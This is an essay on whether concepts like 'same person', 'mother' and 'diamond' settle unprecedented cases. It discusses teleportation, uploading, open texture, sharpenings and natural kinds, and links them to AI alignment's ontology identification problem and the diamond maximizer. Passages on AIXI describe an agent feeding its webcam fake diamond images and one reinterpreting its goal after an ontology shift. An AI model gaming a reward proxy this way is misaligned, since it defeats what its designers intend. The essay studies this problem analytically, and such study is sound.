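# Do "the same person" and "real diamond" have answers in unprecedented cases? Copying, uploading and the limits of human object concepts

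## Valuing an object, and the cases that test it

People value particular things, such as a spouse or a grandmother's ring, and kinds of thing, such as diamond. To do either, they need concepts that determine which person is the spouse and which stones are diamonds. They acquired those concepts in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. No one had ever been copied exactly, and for most of history every diamond came out of the ground. Philosophers disagree about what the concepts imply when circumstances change, and some think they imply nothing. Psychologists have put versions of the question to ordinary people. The question also comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial systems pursue the goals their makers intend, partly because some researchers there cite humans as proof that a mind can keep valuing the same outside things while its picture of the world changes.

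### The thing and the signs of it

Consider a mother whose son has moved abroad and sends her a cheerful message every evening. She enjoys the messages, but what she cares about is her son, and they matter to her mostly as evidence that he is well. Suppose a company offers to send her such messages for the rest of her life, in his style, whatever happens to him. The offer would suit someone who valued the messages themselves, but the mother would refuse it, and she would refuse more readily if the company promised that she would never notice the difference.

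Designers of artificial agents face the same gap. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates it with AIXI, a theoretical agent with vastly more computing power than any real machine. AIXI looks for the programs that best predict its sensory input, and it can pursue only goals about that input. If it has a webcam and the goal of seeing diamonds, it may build a device that feeds the webcam pictures of diamonds. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) makes the more general point that people who build an agent care about what it changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

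As de Blanc also notes, a goal about signs, such as an agent's inputs, conveniently never needs translating when the agent's theory changes. The agent can revise all of its physics and still recognize the same sequence of inputs. The mother could likewise identify "a cheerful message at eight o'clock" whatever she came to believe about what sons ultimately are. But a goal about the son himself depends on her picture of the world, so it may need translating when that picture changes.

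### Ontology, grounding and the diamond maximizer

An ontology here means the set of kinds of things and relations from which someone builds a model of the world. The everyday ontology includes people, tables and marriages, while a chemist's includes atoms and bonds. A concept in either model also needs a grounding, which is whatever connects it to the things outside the mind that it is about. The grounding might be a description that those things fit, a history of contact with samples, or something else.

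De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's model of the world changes but its goal is still defined in terms of the old model. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping some region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. It still has its goal, but it no longer has an obvious way to rank states of the world by it. LessWrong, an online forum with many writers on AI, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives which depended on that faith have become obsolete or even stopped making sense.

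Ontology identification is the problem of making a goal refer to the same external things however the agent comes to represent the world. The standard thought experiment for studying it is the diamond maximizer, an imagined agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its inventors picked diamond because it looked easy to define. The version on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on alignment, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (sharing electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. It defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The designers do not have to define kindness or fairness, and the exercise allows the agent practically unlimited computing power. So if designers still cannot say how to build it, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason alignment is hard.

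According to Arbital, getting an agent to value diamond remains hard for two separate reasons. The designers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, a problem we can call the unknown substrate. They can specify atoms with six protons, but protons are made of quarks, and quarks may have unknown parts. The designers may also know exactly what diamond is but not where to find it in the agent's model, which the agent built in its own format. We can call this the unknown representation. Arbital's prediction is that the second problem will arise much earlier than the first, because an agent will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

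The same article gives a strange example of this failure. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and build an agent that can entertain only hypotheses about classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses include them. The simplest explanation left is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the supposed simulation, and it is unclear what that would look like to its designers. A human would simply decide that carbon atoms had turned out to be nuclei with six protons, and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this step of restating a goal in the terms of a new ontology "rebinding", and the article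 states that it has no candidate formula for it.

A reader commenting under the Arbital article argues that the problem comes from the choice of example, because diamond looks so easy to define that designers are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, an approach everyone agrees is a dead end for serious purposes. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could presumably use the same learning to identify programmers under a new physical theory. This seems a fair objection to handwritten definitions, but the agent's success would then depend on how well learned concepts apply to new cases, and human concepts are the best-known examples of learned concepts.

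### One and the same, or exactly alike

The diamond maximizer does not care which diamonds it has. If a thief replaces one of its diamonds with another of the same size, the maximizer has lost nothing. Husbands and wives are not interchangeable in this way, and explaining why requires a distinction that philosophers draw between two senses of "the same".

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit uses billiard balls to distinguish qualitative identity from numerical identity. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If Parfit paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball, and so numerically identical with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* defines numerical identity as the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. Two poodles are more alike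 than a poodle and a Great Dane, but on the standard view numerical identity does not come in degrees, though philosophers dispute whether it can ever be vague.

In everyday talk, people use "the same person" to mean both the same individual and someone with the same qualities. When they say a man is "not the same person" since his accident, they mean that his character has changed. Parfit remarks that someone may expect not to be the same person after his marriage, and that this does not make marriage a form of death. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) illustrates the reverse case, in which two different individuals have the same qualities, by imagining a twin who duplicates him down to the last molecule. Chalmers would survive the killing of his twin, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would die, and the twin's survival would be at best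 some consolation.

The distinction between a thing and its signs also applies to people. A court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that the accused is the burglar. But *Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that having those fingerprints is not what makes him the burglar, because he could lose his fingers and survive, and someone else could have identical prints. What it takes for a person to continue existing from one time to another, which the encyclopedia calls the persistence question, is separate from how anyone finds out whether they have.

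Parfit uses a billiard ball to explain the standard answer to the persistence question for most physical objects. The red ball on the table today is last year's white ball only if a line runs through space and time from one to the other, with a billiard ball at every point on it, and the ball's existence at each point is partly caused by its existence at the point just before. The details vary with the kind of object. A caterpillar survives becoming a butterfly, but a self-portrait does not survive if the artist gradually paints it over into a portrait of his father, even though the two pictures are far more alike than the caterpillar and the butterfly. Some questions remain unsettled, such as whether a watch exists during the month it spends in pieces on a repairer's shelf.

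People usually don't have to decide which facts make someone the same person. The husband who comes home in the evening looks like the man who left in the morning, remembers the morning, consists of nearly the same matter, has followed an unbroken path through the town, and has no rival claiming to be him. Because all these facts hold together, his wife never has to ask which of them makes him her husband. A concept's familiar range consists of the cases in which people learned it and use it, where such facts reliably occur together. Philosophers invent other cases, in which some of the facts hold and others don't.

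### Five cases

In Parfit's teleporter story, a traveler presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record is sent by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exact copy of his brain and body out of entirely new matter. The person who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and finds the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

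Parfit calls the second case the Branch-Line Case. After several years of such journeys, the traveler presses the button and stays awake. The attendant explains that a new scanner records his blueprint without destroying his body, and that in an hour he will be able to talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he can expect to die within days. The man on Mars is healthy, loves the same wife, and has the drafts of the traveler's unfinished book and all his intentions for it. Everything true of the man who arrived on Mars in the first case is also true of this one, but now the man on Earth is still alive.

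Scan-and-copy uploading resembles teleportation, except that the mind goes to a computer instead of another planet. In the version Chalmers describes, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons in each layer and their connections, and load this record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. This destroys the brain, though a fine enough scanner might someday leave it intact, which would give uploading its own Branch-Line Case. Unlike the teleporter, which rebuilds a body of flesh, uploading keeps only the functional organization, the pattern of what causes what, in a quite different material. Whether the result is conscious at all therefore becomes a question in a way that it does not for the teleporter.

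Gradual replacement can slowly produce the same computer. A tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to reproduce its behavior, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has one percent of his brain replaced this way each month for a hundred months. If each new part does exactly what the old one did, Dave behaves throughout as he would have otherwise, and might not notice any change. Similar replacement happens in ordinary life. A wooden ship may contain none of its original planks after fifty years of repairs, and a human body replaces most of its cells several times over, though some brain cells are an exception.

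The last case is manufactured diamond, which is already on sale. Manufacturers have made it since the 1950s, either by subjecting carbon to great heat and pressure or by letting it settle out of a hot gas, layer by layer, onto a seed crystal. Its atoms have the same four bonds as those in a mined stone, and a jeweler with a magnifying glass generally can't tell the two apart, though a laboratory can. They differ in origin, since the mined stone formed deep in the Earth, usually more than a billion years ago, and the other was made in a factory over some weeks. People ask whether manufactured diamond is real diamond, which is a question about what kind of thing it is, while the other four cases raise questions about one individual.

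### Two questions and three possible answers

Human concepts may pick out their objects reliably only in familiar cases, which machine learning calls "on-distribution" when they resemble the cases a system was trained on. Wives reliably recognize their husbands at breakfast, but this may or may not be evidence about how the concept of "the same person" applies when a replicator copies someone. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong said of extreme changes of ontology, in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), that it can be "really not clear what to do".

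One can also ask whether there is a correct answer outside that range. Parfit quotes a doubt from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that looking for the logical requirements of "same person" in unprecedented circumstances presupposes that "words have some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit replied that the doubt might be justified if people had no reaction to such stories, but most readers react strongly, and their beliefs are about themselves and their own survival, not words. He went on to argue that some of those beliefs are false. Whether there is a correct answer is a separate question from whether people agree, since they might all agree about a case that has no correct answer or be hopelessly divided over one that does.

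In the first story, the traveler's wife meets the man from Mars at the spaceport and wants to know whether he is her husband. One possible answer is that a hidden fact settles this. He either is her husband or isn't, and she could be wrong about it through forty years of contented marriage.

Another view is that the answer has to be chosen. Past use of "husband" and "same person" did not settle this case, so she, or the society she lives in, must extend the words to cover it, and can do so for better or worse reasons. Arbital's article describes rebinding this way. Once people think of minds as having parts, they have to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has only some of those parts. The article treats this as a question of value that no further fact about chimpanzee brains would settle.

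Alternatively, the case is indeterminate. The wife could know every fact, including what both machines did to every atom, and "Is he my husband?" would still have no correct answer. She could adopt a convention for answering it, but on this view the convention would not make either answer true of him at the moment he stepped out of the machine.

The answer need not be the same for every concept. Chalmers finds it natural to think that the question about the repaired ship is in some sense verbal, or a matter for stipulation, but that the question of whether a person survives is deeper. He also mentions that one could resist the conclusion that Dave survives his hundred months by holding that personal identity has indeterminate cases or comes in degrees.

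## Open texture and other ways a concept can leave a case undecided

If the question about the repaired ship is a matter for stipulation, then people have long talked about "the same ship" without settling what those words imply about such a ship. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that most words for things in the world leave some cases unsettled in this way. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, which wanted to tie the meaning of statements to observation, and he set out the idea in *Verifiability*, a 1945 symposium paper. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, notes that Waismann called it *Porosität der Begriffe* (the porosity of concepts) in German, and that William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture".

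### The cat, the gold and the chair

Waismann was arguing against the theory that a statement about a material object means no more than the experiences that would verify it. If the theory is right, we should be able to list experiences that together prove there is a cat next door. Waismann imagines going next door, seeing a cat, patting it and making it purr. He then supposes that the creature later grows gigantic, or dies and comes back to life. The listed experiences don't settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and Waismann did not think a longer list would help.

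He argued that we can't conclusively verify the statement about the cat because we have no complete definition of "cat". We have no complete definition because we can never finish describing a material thing. We can always add another detail, and that detail might be a reason to apply the word or withhold it.

His other example, gold, is more telling because it seems to have an exact definition. In 1945 one could define gold by its spectrum, the characteristic lines in the light it gives off. Suppose someone finds a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but also emits a new sort of radiation. Waismann expected readers to object that such things do not happen. He agreed, but replied that they might happen, and his argument needs only that possibility. People defined gold to distinguish it from other metals and from alloys. This was enough for their purposes,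 so they never limited the concept in other directions.

Wittgenstein's version, in section 80 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, concerns a chair. Someone goes to fetch it, but it disappears from sight, so he concludes it was an illusion. A few moments later he can see and touch it again, so he decides the disappearance was the illusion. Then it disappears again, or seems to. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules ready for deciding if such a thing may be called a "chair", whether we miss such rules when we use the word, and whether their absence means we attach no meaning to it. He clearly expects us to answer no to all three. A few sections later he imagines a man who checks for an abyss behind his front door every time he goes out. The man may be right one day, but that gives nobody else a reason to doubt the ground outside.

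### What the argument establishes

According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, an article on the history of the idea, Waismann did not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. He can seem to infer a limit on meaning from a limit on knowledge. In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarizes Waismann's argument as the claim that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all. But a rule can cover cases that its writers never envisaged. If no load over two tonnes may cross a bridge, then a three-tonne elephant may not cross it, even if nobody considered elephants when writing the rule.

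So the argument needs more than a lack of foresight, and Waismann's examples supply it. People recognize cats by features that have always gone together, such as their shape, size, parentage and the fact that they die only once, so nobody has had to decide which of these a creature could lack and still be a cat. If a creature has some of these features but not others, there is no earlier decision to apply. The argument shows that people define terms expecting certain facts to hold and cannot list every way those facts might fail, but it does not yet show that the cases their definitions leave undecided have no correct answer.

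The philosopher Stewart Shapiro and the linguist Craige Roberts make that further claim part of the definition. In *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), they call a term open-textured if there could be an object for which nothing in the term's established use or in the facts outside language determines whether the term applies. They add that open texture often shows up when a presupposition fails, and they take an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Adoption and stepmothers aside, people could once assume that the same woman produced the ovum, carried the child and brought it up. Medicine has since made it possible for three different women to do these things. Blackburn thinks it is now fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother.

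Philosophers disagree about how far open texture extends. Waismann attributed it to most empirical concepts but excluded logic and mathematics. Ogleznev explains that one of Waismann's test cases was Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify it by checking every even number, because there are infinitely many, but there is no doubt about what an even number is. In *Open texture clarified*, Vecht (2020) argues that every concept is open-textured except mathematical concepts with algebraic definitions. Vecht also shows that a concept is open-textured exactly when the class of analytic sentences (sentences true by meaning alone) that use it can change. "Whoever gives birth to a child is its mother" may once have seemed analytic, but parents who use a surrogate now deny it.

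A word can have open texture and still be clear. Shapiro and Roberts call a term clear if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people use it, and precise if it has a determinate application in every conceivable situation. They suspect that only mathematics has precise terms. On their view, a wife's concept of her husband could be clear without being precise.

### One ring, five kinds of trouble

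Suppose a woman inherits a ring and wonders whether the sentence "This ring is gold" is true. She may be unsure only because she doesn't know what the ring is made of. It is either gold or gilded brass, and a jeweler could tell her which. If it falls into the sea before anyone tests it, nobody will ever know, but it will still have been one or the other.

If her brother insists that the ring is brass, their disagreement is a fact about the two of them, and one of them is mistaken about the ring.

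Or a cousin may say that the ring is obviously gold because of its color. The word "gold" is ambiguous, since it can mean a metal or a color, and the confusion ends once she says which she meant.

Now suppose the jeweler reports that the ring is an alloy of gold and copper. People will call it a gold ring if it is 95 percent gold and won't if it is 2 percent gold, but no particular percentage in between seems to make the difference. This is vagueness. Waismann's examples were "heap" and "pink", and he thought more accurate rules could remedy it. Shapiro and Roberts suggest we could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 meters, and jewelers could likewise agree on a minimum percentage of gold.

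If the ring is pure metal and passes every test for gold, but emits Waismann's new radiation, the problem is open texture. The jeweler has finished testing, everyone is talking about the metal, and a rule about percentages doesn't help. Nobody could have written a rule for this case in advance, because nobody knew about such radiation. Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness", since the use of a word may be completely steady until a strange case comes along. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness.

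In practice the two often occur together. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied Waismann's term to law, and Ogleznev discusses Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Roller skates and toy trucks are ordinary borderline cases, which the rule's drafter could have mentioned. The Segway, a two-wheeled stand-up electric scooter, reached the market decades after Hart wrote, but a court can still be asked to decide whether the rule bans it.

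### Sharpenings

A standard way to define indeterminacy in a sentence uses sharpenings. A sharpening makes a concept precise while respecting all its settled uses. Any admissible sharpening of "mother" must count a woman who conceived, bore and brought up a child as the child's mother, and must not count the child's uncle. It must also preserve the links between words, so that if one person is another's mother, the other is her child. No admissible sharpening has a better claim to be correct than any other.

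According to supervaluationism, a sentence is determinately true if it is true on every admissible sharpening and determinately false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it is indeterminate.

Suppose a girl called Mia grew from Ann's ovum, Beth carried her, and Carol brought her up. On the genetic sharpening of "mother", a child's mother is the woman who produced the ovum. On the gestational sharpening, she is the woman who carried the child, and on the rearing sharpening, she is the woman who brought the child up.

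| Sentence | Genetic | Gestational | Rearing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is Mia's mother. | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| The midwife is Mia's mother. | false | false | false | determinately false |
| Ann, Beth or Carol is Mia's mother. | true | true | true | determinately true |
| Mia has exactly one mother. | true | true | true | determinately true |

Some statements about Mia are still determinately true or false. Anyone who says the midwife is her mother is mistaken. The third sentence is odder, because it is determinately true that one of the three women is the mother, but not determinately true of any particular one. Critics consider this a defect, while defenders answer that the sentence is true on every sharpening.

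The wife at the spaceport could draw up a similar table. If one sharpening of "the same person" requires the same body and another requires only the same memories and character, caused in the right way, then "He is my husband" is false on the first and true on the second. If both sharpenings are admissible, the sentence is indeterminate.

### Where the set of sharpenings comes from

All these results depend on which sharpenings *A* includes. If we add a fourth, on which a child's mothers are all the women who played any of the three parts, then "Mia has exactly one mother" is no longer determinately true, although nothing about Mia has changed.

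With an ordinary vague word, people know roughly what *A* contains. Each sharpening of "tall", for example, just sets a different minimum height. Open texture is harder because, before the strange case turns up, nobody knows in what respect the word will need sharpening. According to Shapiro and Roberts, this is why Waismann thought more exact rules cannot remove open texture. A doctor in 1900 trying to make "mother" more precise might have worried about foster care, but would have had no reason to distinguish the woman who produced the ovum from the woman who carried the child.

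If a sharpening is just a way of sorting all possible cases, the doctor's limitations don't matter, because the full set of sharpenings existed in 1900 even if nobody could have written it out. But that set contains far too much. Until doctors could move an ovum from one woman to another, a single woman did everything involved in being a mother, apart from raising the child. Every past use of "mother" therefore fits the rule that the mother is whichever of the women involved is tallest. People reject this rule because height has nothing to do with why they care who someone's mother is. That is a good reason, but it is a judgment about the purpose of the concept, and people may not have to make such judgments until a case arises in which the rules give different answers.

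Wittgenstein's comparison of blurred and sharp pictures illustrates this difficulty. If a picture contains a blurred red rectangle, one can draw several sharp rectangles that match it about equally well. But if the colors merge without any hint of an outline, one might as well draw a circle or a heart, and "anything—and nothing—is right". He thought that anyone who looks for definitions of the concepts of ethics or aesthetics is in this position. In unprecedented cases, then, the formula for indeterminacy still applies, but most of the difficulty in using it lies in deciding which sharpenings belong in *A*.

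People generally cope when a strange case arises, and Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways they do so. A community may decide the case, let the word acquire two senses, or let its application vary with the interests of the people using it. It may also coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Some open texture usually remains after any of these.

Waismann thought there may be no sharp answer to whether a community that extends a word has kept its old meaning or given it a new one, because "the same meaning" is itself a blurred expression. He made this point when he asked whether words like "time" and "pain" change their meaning once people can measure what they name. In a later article he argued that scientists sometimes have to depart from common language, and he took Einstein's work on simultaneity as the classical example. Before 1905, people assumed that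 two events either happened at the same time or didn't. Einstein showed that the answer depends on a frame of reference, roughly the observer's state of motion. In Waismann's view, Einstein did not discover this by studying how people used "simultaneous", since the word then had only one use. Waismann's point about sameness of meaning, if right, also applies to values. If the wife accepts the man from Mars, the question of whether she still values what she valued before may be no more determinate than the question about her husband.

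### The objection that every case has a hidden answer

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, deny that there is any indeterminacy of this kind. They hold that every meaningful sentence is either true or false. On their view, some exact number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but nobody can know what it is. The view implies that Ann either is Mia's mother or isn't, whether or not anyone can find out which.

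The main argument for epistemicism is that denying it seems to lead to a contradiction. Suppose "Ann is Mia's mother" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if and only if Ann is Mia's mother, and false if and only if she isn't. Since it is not true, Ann is not Mia's mother. But since it is also not false, it is not the case that Ann is not Mia's mother, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

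Epistemicists also explain why nobody could find the boundary. If people had used "heap" slightly differently, the boundary would have been in a slightly different place, and nobody would have noticed. Someone who named the right number would therefore be right only by luck, and so wouldn't know where the boundary is.

The sharpening account avoids the contradiction. On that account, "Ann is Mia's mother" is not determinately true, but it doesn't follow that Ann isn't Mia's mother, since that isn't determinately true either. "Either Ann is Mia's mother or she isn't" is true on every sharpening, so the account keeps this law of logic. Epistemicists think we shouldn't have to give up the inference from "it is not determinately true that Ann is the mother" to "she is not the mother" to explain what they regard as ordinary ignorance.

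Open texture raises a different problem for epistemicism. Countless small facts about how people talk might conceivably add up to an exact boundary for "heap". But when the woman who produced the ovum always carried the child too, people's use of "mother" fitted the genetic and gestational sharpenings equally well. An epistemicist has to hold that something still favored one of them, perhaps what people would have said if asked, or perhaps the greater naturalness of one of the two relations. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and Waismann's argument doesn't, since it concerns what people have put into their definitions. But if an epistemicist and a supervaluationist both know everything about Ann, Beth and Carol, no further test would settle their disagreement. The disagreement could still matter to the wife at the spaceport, because she has reason to fear that she is wrong only if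 there is a fact of the matter.

### The objection that discovery can close the gap

The other objection is that a gap in a word's definition need not be a gap in its meaning. Following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, many philosophers hold that a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples to which people apply it, even if they don't know what that nature is. Chemists now identify gold as the element whose atoms have 79 protons. If the atoms of Waismann's radiating substance have 79 protons, it is gold with a surprising property. Chemists already treat the known radioactive forms of gold this way, so Waismann's best-known example is probably his weakest.

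Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this objection, but they doubt that the objection applies as widely as its supporters suppose. It works only in worlds that divide into kinds much as ours does. It also requires that people mean a word to name a natural kind, and it is not obvious whose intentions count or how one would discover them. People classify things for many purposes besides science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges. Putnam himself granted that which properties are important depends on one's interests. Scientists also don't need terms that cover every imaginable case. Biologists need concepts that work for the creatures of this planet, or for creatures with a similar history, but they don't need to decide whether something that came back from the dead would still be a cat.

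So the objection is strong when there is a hidden structure to find and people were already willing to let it settle the question. "Gold" meets both conditions, but "mother" seems to fail the second. Geneticists can establish beyond doubt whose ovum Mia came from, but this does not settle whether Ann is her mother unless people have agreed that the ovum is what counts.

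## What counts as diamond: definitions, samples and hidden structure

Chemists can define gold by counting protons, but a definition of diamond also has to specify how the atoms are arranged. Diamond and graphite, the soft gray material in pencils, are both carbon and differ only in how their atoms join together. The definition that alignment researchers wrote for the diamond maximizer counts the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. An early draft had "three" instead of "four". Each carbon atom in graphite bonds to three others, so an agent with that goal could have succeeded perfectly without making any diamond.

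### Counting neighbors

To score a substance, we look at each carbon atom in turn and add one to the total if it has four carbon neighbors.

| Substance | Carbon atoms that count | What people call it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | none | not diamond |
| A jeweler's diamond | all but the surface atoms and a few beside impurities | diamond |
| Lonsdaleite | all but the surface atoms and a few beside impurities | "hexagonal diamond", or a separate mineral |
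| Tetrahedral amorphous carbon | most | "diamond-like carbon" |
| Neopentane | one in five | not diamond |
| Adamantane | none | not diamond |

Defining diamond as carbon atoms that each have four carbon neighbors classifies graphite and a jeweler's diamond roughly correctly. But the definition excludes atoms on a diamond's surface, which have at most three carbon neighbors because there is no carbon above them. These are only about one atom in ten million in a one-carat stone, but roughly a tenth of the atoms in a grain five nanometers across. The definition also excludes the carbon atoms next to the boron atoms that make some diamonds blue. A jeweler would count all of these carbon atoms as part of the diamond.

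Lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond, is harder to judge. Ordinary diamond, which crystallographers call cubic, consists of buckled honeycomb layers stacked in a pattern that repeats every three layers. In 1962 researchers predicted a hexagonal form that would repeat every two layers, and in 1967 another team reported finding it in a meteorite from Arizona. Skeptics replied that the meteorite contained only cubic diamond with many defects, which produces a very similar X-ray pattern. According to Scientific American's *Fresh claim of making elusive 'hexagonal' diamond is the strongest yet* (2026), the best evidence so far comes from physicists in China who squeezed graphite at 200,000 times atmospheric pressure. They obtained millimeter-sized samples slightly harder than cubic diamond. Their university's announcement, *ZZU team synthesizes bulk hexagonal diamond* (Zhengzhou University, 2026),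 describes the material as pure. The atom count would not have helped settle the dispute, because hexagonal diamond and defective cubic diamond both score close to the maximum.

Tetrahedral amorphous carbon is a hard coating for tools and machine parts. Most of its atoms have four carbon neighbors, but they form no regular crystal.

If every carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms counts as diamond, then so does the central atom in each molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas. Each cholesterol molecule contains two such atoms, so a large egg, with about 200 milligrams of cholesterol, contains as much diamond by this definition as a 0.06-carat stone.

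Counting only carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors can also leave out atoms arranged as they are in diamond. The ten carbon atoms in adamantane have the same arrangement as atoms in a diamond crystal, and chemists named the molecule for the resemblance. But hydrogen atoms take up the remaining bonds, so none of the ten has more than three carbon neighbors. Petroleum contains adamantane and larger molecules with the same structure. One of these, triamantane, has eighteen carbon atoms, but only one counts because the others have fewer than four carbon neighbors.

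### Repairs

Designers who want to exclude neopentane and eggs could count an atom only if each of its four neighbors also has four carbon neighbors. That works, but it also excludes another layer of atoms from every real diamond. To include the surface, they could instead count every atom that passed the original test and every carbon atom bonded to one. That rule covers the jeweler's whole stone, but it also counts all five carbon atoms in neopentane.

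Perhaps they should set a minimum size, such as a thousand qualifying atoms joined together. A speck with exactly a thousand would then stop being diamond if it lost one, and the amorphous coating would still pass. Requiring the cubic crystal pattern would exclude both the coating and lonsdaleite. But every real crystal has faults, so the designers would also have to decide how many to allow. One analysis of lonsdaleite samples found cubic and hexagonal stacking in about equal amounts, which led some researchers to prefer the name "stacking disordered diamond".

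The problems with size and faults are cases of ordinary vagueness, and a committee could deal with them by choosing numerical cutoffs. Lonsdaleite looks more like a case of open texture, because nobody had a reason to say whether the stacking of the layers mattered until someone thought of a second way to stack them.

The inventors of the diamond maximizer thought any precise definition of diamond would do, even if it didn't always match ordinary use, provided that the agent couldn't get its highest score from something people wouldn't recognize as diamond. Neopentane is harmless by that standard, because an agent with a fixed supply of carbon would score about five times as much by making diamond. Lonsdaleite is a more serious problem because it scores the same as ordinary diamond, as would some other carbon crystals that chemists have predicted but not made. The agent would presumably make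 whichever took the fewest resources to make.

In a chemist's computer model of a diamond, every modeled atom has four modeled neighbors. The definition still excludes the model, because a carbon atom must have a nucleus with six protons, and the model contains only a description of one. This seems right, since nobody can wear the modeled stone or cut glass with it.

But people who had spent their whole lives inside a simulation might dig up hard, clear stones and call them diamonds. If they adopted the same definition and then learned that they were in a simulation, they would have to conclude that they had never seen a diamond. The agent from Arbital that could conceive only of classical atoms is in a similar position with our stones. Arbital describes it as caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms, so a diamond made of quarks is worth nothing to it.

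### Starting from samples

Kripke and Putnam proposed an account of words like "gold" that name natural kinds, the classes of things that seem to share an underlying nature. The account can also be applied to "diamond", and it implies that people can use the word correctly without having a definition.

In the simplest form of the account, early speakers had some sample stones in front of them, and by "diamond" they meant those stones and anything else with the same underlying nature. If a few of the stones were white topaz, the nature of the majority determines what the word refers to. Other people learned the word from these speakers and passed it on, so someone who has never seen a diamond can still talk about diamonds. Diamonds had this underlying nature long before chemists discovered what it was.

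Putnam's best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, called XYZ. A visitor from Earth might call it water, but Putnam thinks the visitor would be wrong, even at a time when no one could tell the two liquids apart. What "water" refers to depends partly on what is actually in our rivers, not just on what speakers have in their heads.

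On this account, cubic zirconia, a common imitation of diamond, is clearly not diamond. It is a compound of zirconium and oxygen, so it doesn't share the nature of the samples, however much it looks like them. A jeweler who mistook it for diamond in 1750 would have been wrong, although no one knew then that diamond was carbon. If the nature that counts is structure, laboratory-grown stones are diamonds, because their atoms are arranged as they are in mined stones.

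The account also avoids some of the trouble with counting atoms. It classifies pieces of stuff, so a surface atom belongs to a diamond as bark belongs to a tree. Neopentane doesn't count as diamond because it shares one detail with the samples but not their overall structure. The samples for people inside the simulation were simulated stones, so their word "diamond" refers to whatever nature those stones have. They can learn that this nature is a pattern in a computer and still call the stones diamonds.

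Someone who values diamond would hope for that last result, because it lets the goal survive a revolution in physics. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, notes that Putnam started partly from a similar concern. Putnam wanted to explain how people can learn radically new things about acids and still be talking about acids.

### The qua problem

The account relies on "the same underlying nature", but a sample belongs to many kinds at once. The stone in a speaker's hand is a piece of carbon, a crystal, a piece of carbon with four bonds per atom, a cubic crystal of such carbon, and a thing that formed deep in the Earth. Pointing at it doesn't show which of these kinds the speaker means. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker could be naming the stone as a member of any of them. More samples from the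 same mines won't help, because they belong to all of these kinds too.

One remedy is to use negative samples as well. A speaker who points to graphite and says "not that" rules out "diamond" meaning carbon in general. But until the 1960s no one had a piece of lonsdaleite to point to, and before people could manufacture diamond no one could say whether a factory-made stone would count as diamond.

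Putnam had a more general answer. According to Hacking, Putnam held that two things are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties. Importance depends on people's interests, but the important properties are normally structural, meaning what the stuff is ultimately made of and how its parts fit together. Hacking thinks this formulation avoided the qua problem from the start.

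Hacking's own example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric acid with three or four times as much hydrochloric acid. Alchemists prized it because it dissolves gold, which neither acid does alone. For them, a new batch was the same liquid as the last one if it dissolved gold. A strict essentialist, who thinks the members of every natural kind must share an essence, would say that aqua regia isn't a natural kind because it is a mixture with no exact proportions.

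This answer seems to me the best one available in spirit, but it makes the account less decisive than it first appeared.

If interests decide which properties matter, a toolmaker who wants hardness and a jeweler who wants cubic crystals may start from the same samples and extend "diamond" to different things. Putnam accepted consequences of this kind. He asked whether a single isotope of iron is the same substance as ordinary iron, which is a mixture of isotopes. He answered that it may depend on our interests, and added, "This is the sort of talk Kripke hates!" The diamond maximizer would face much the same question about carbon-14.

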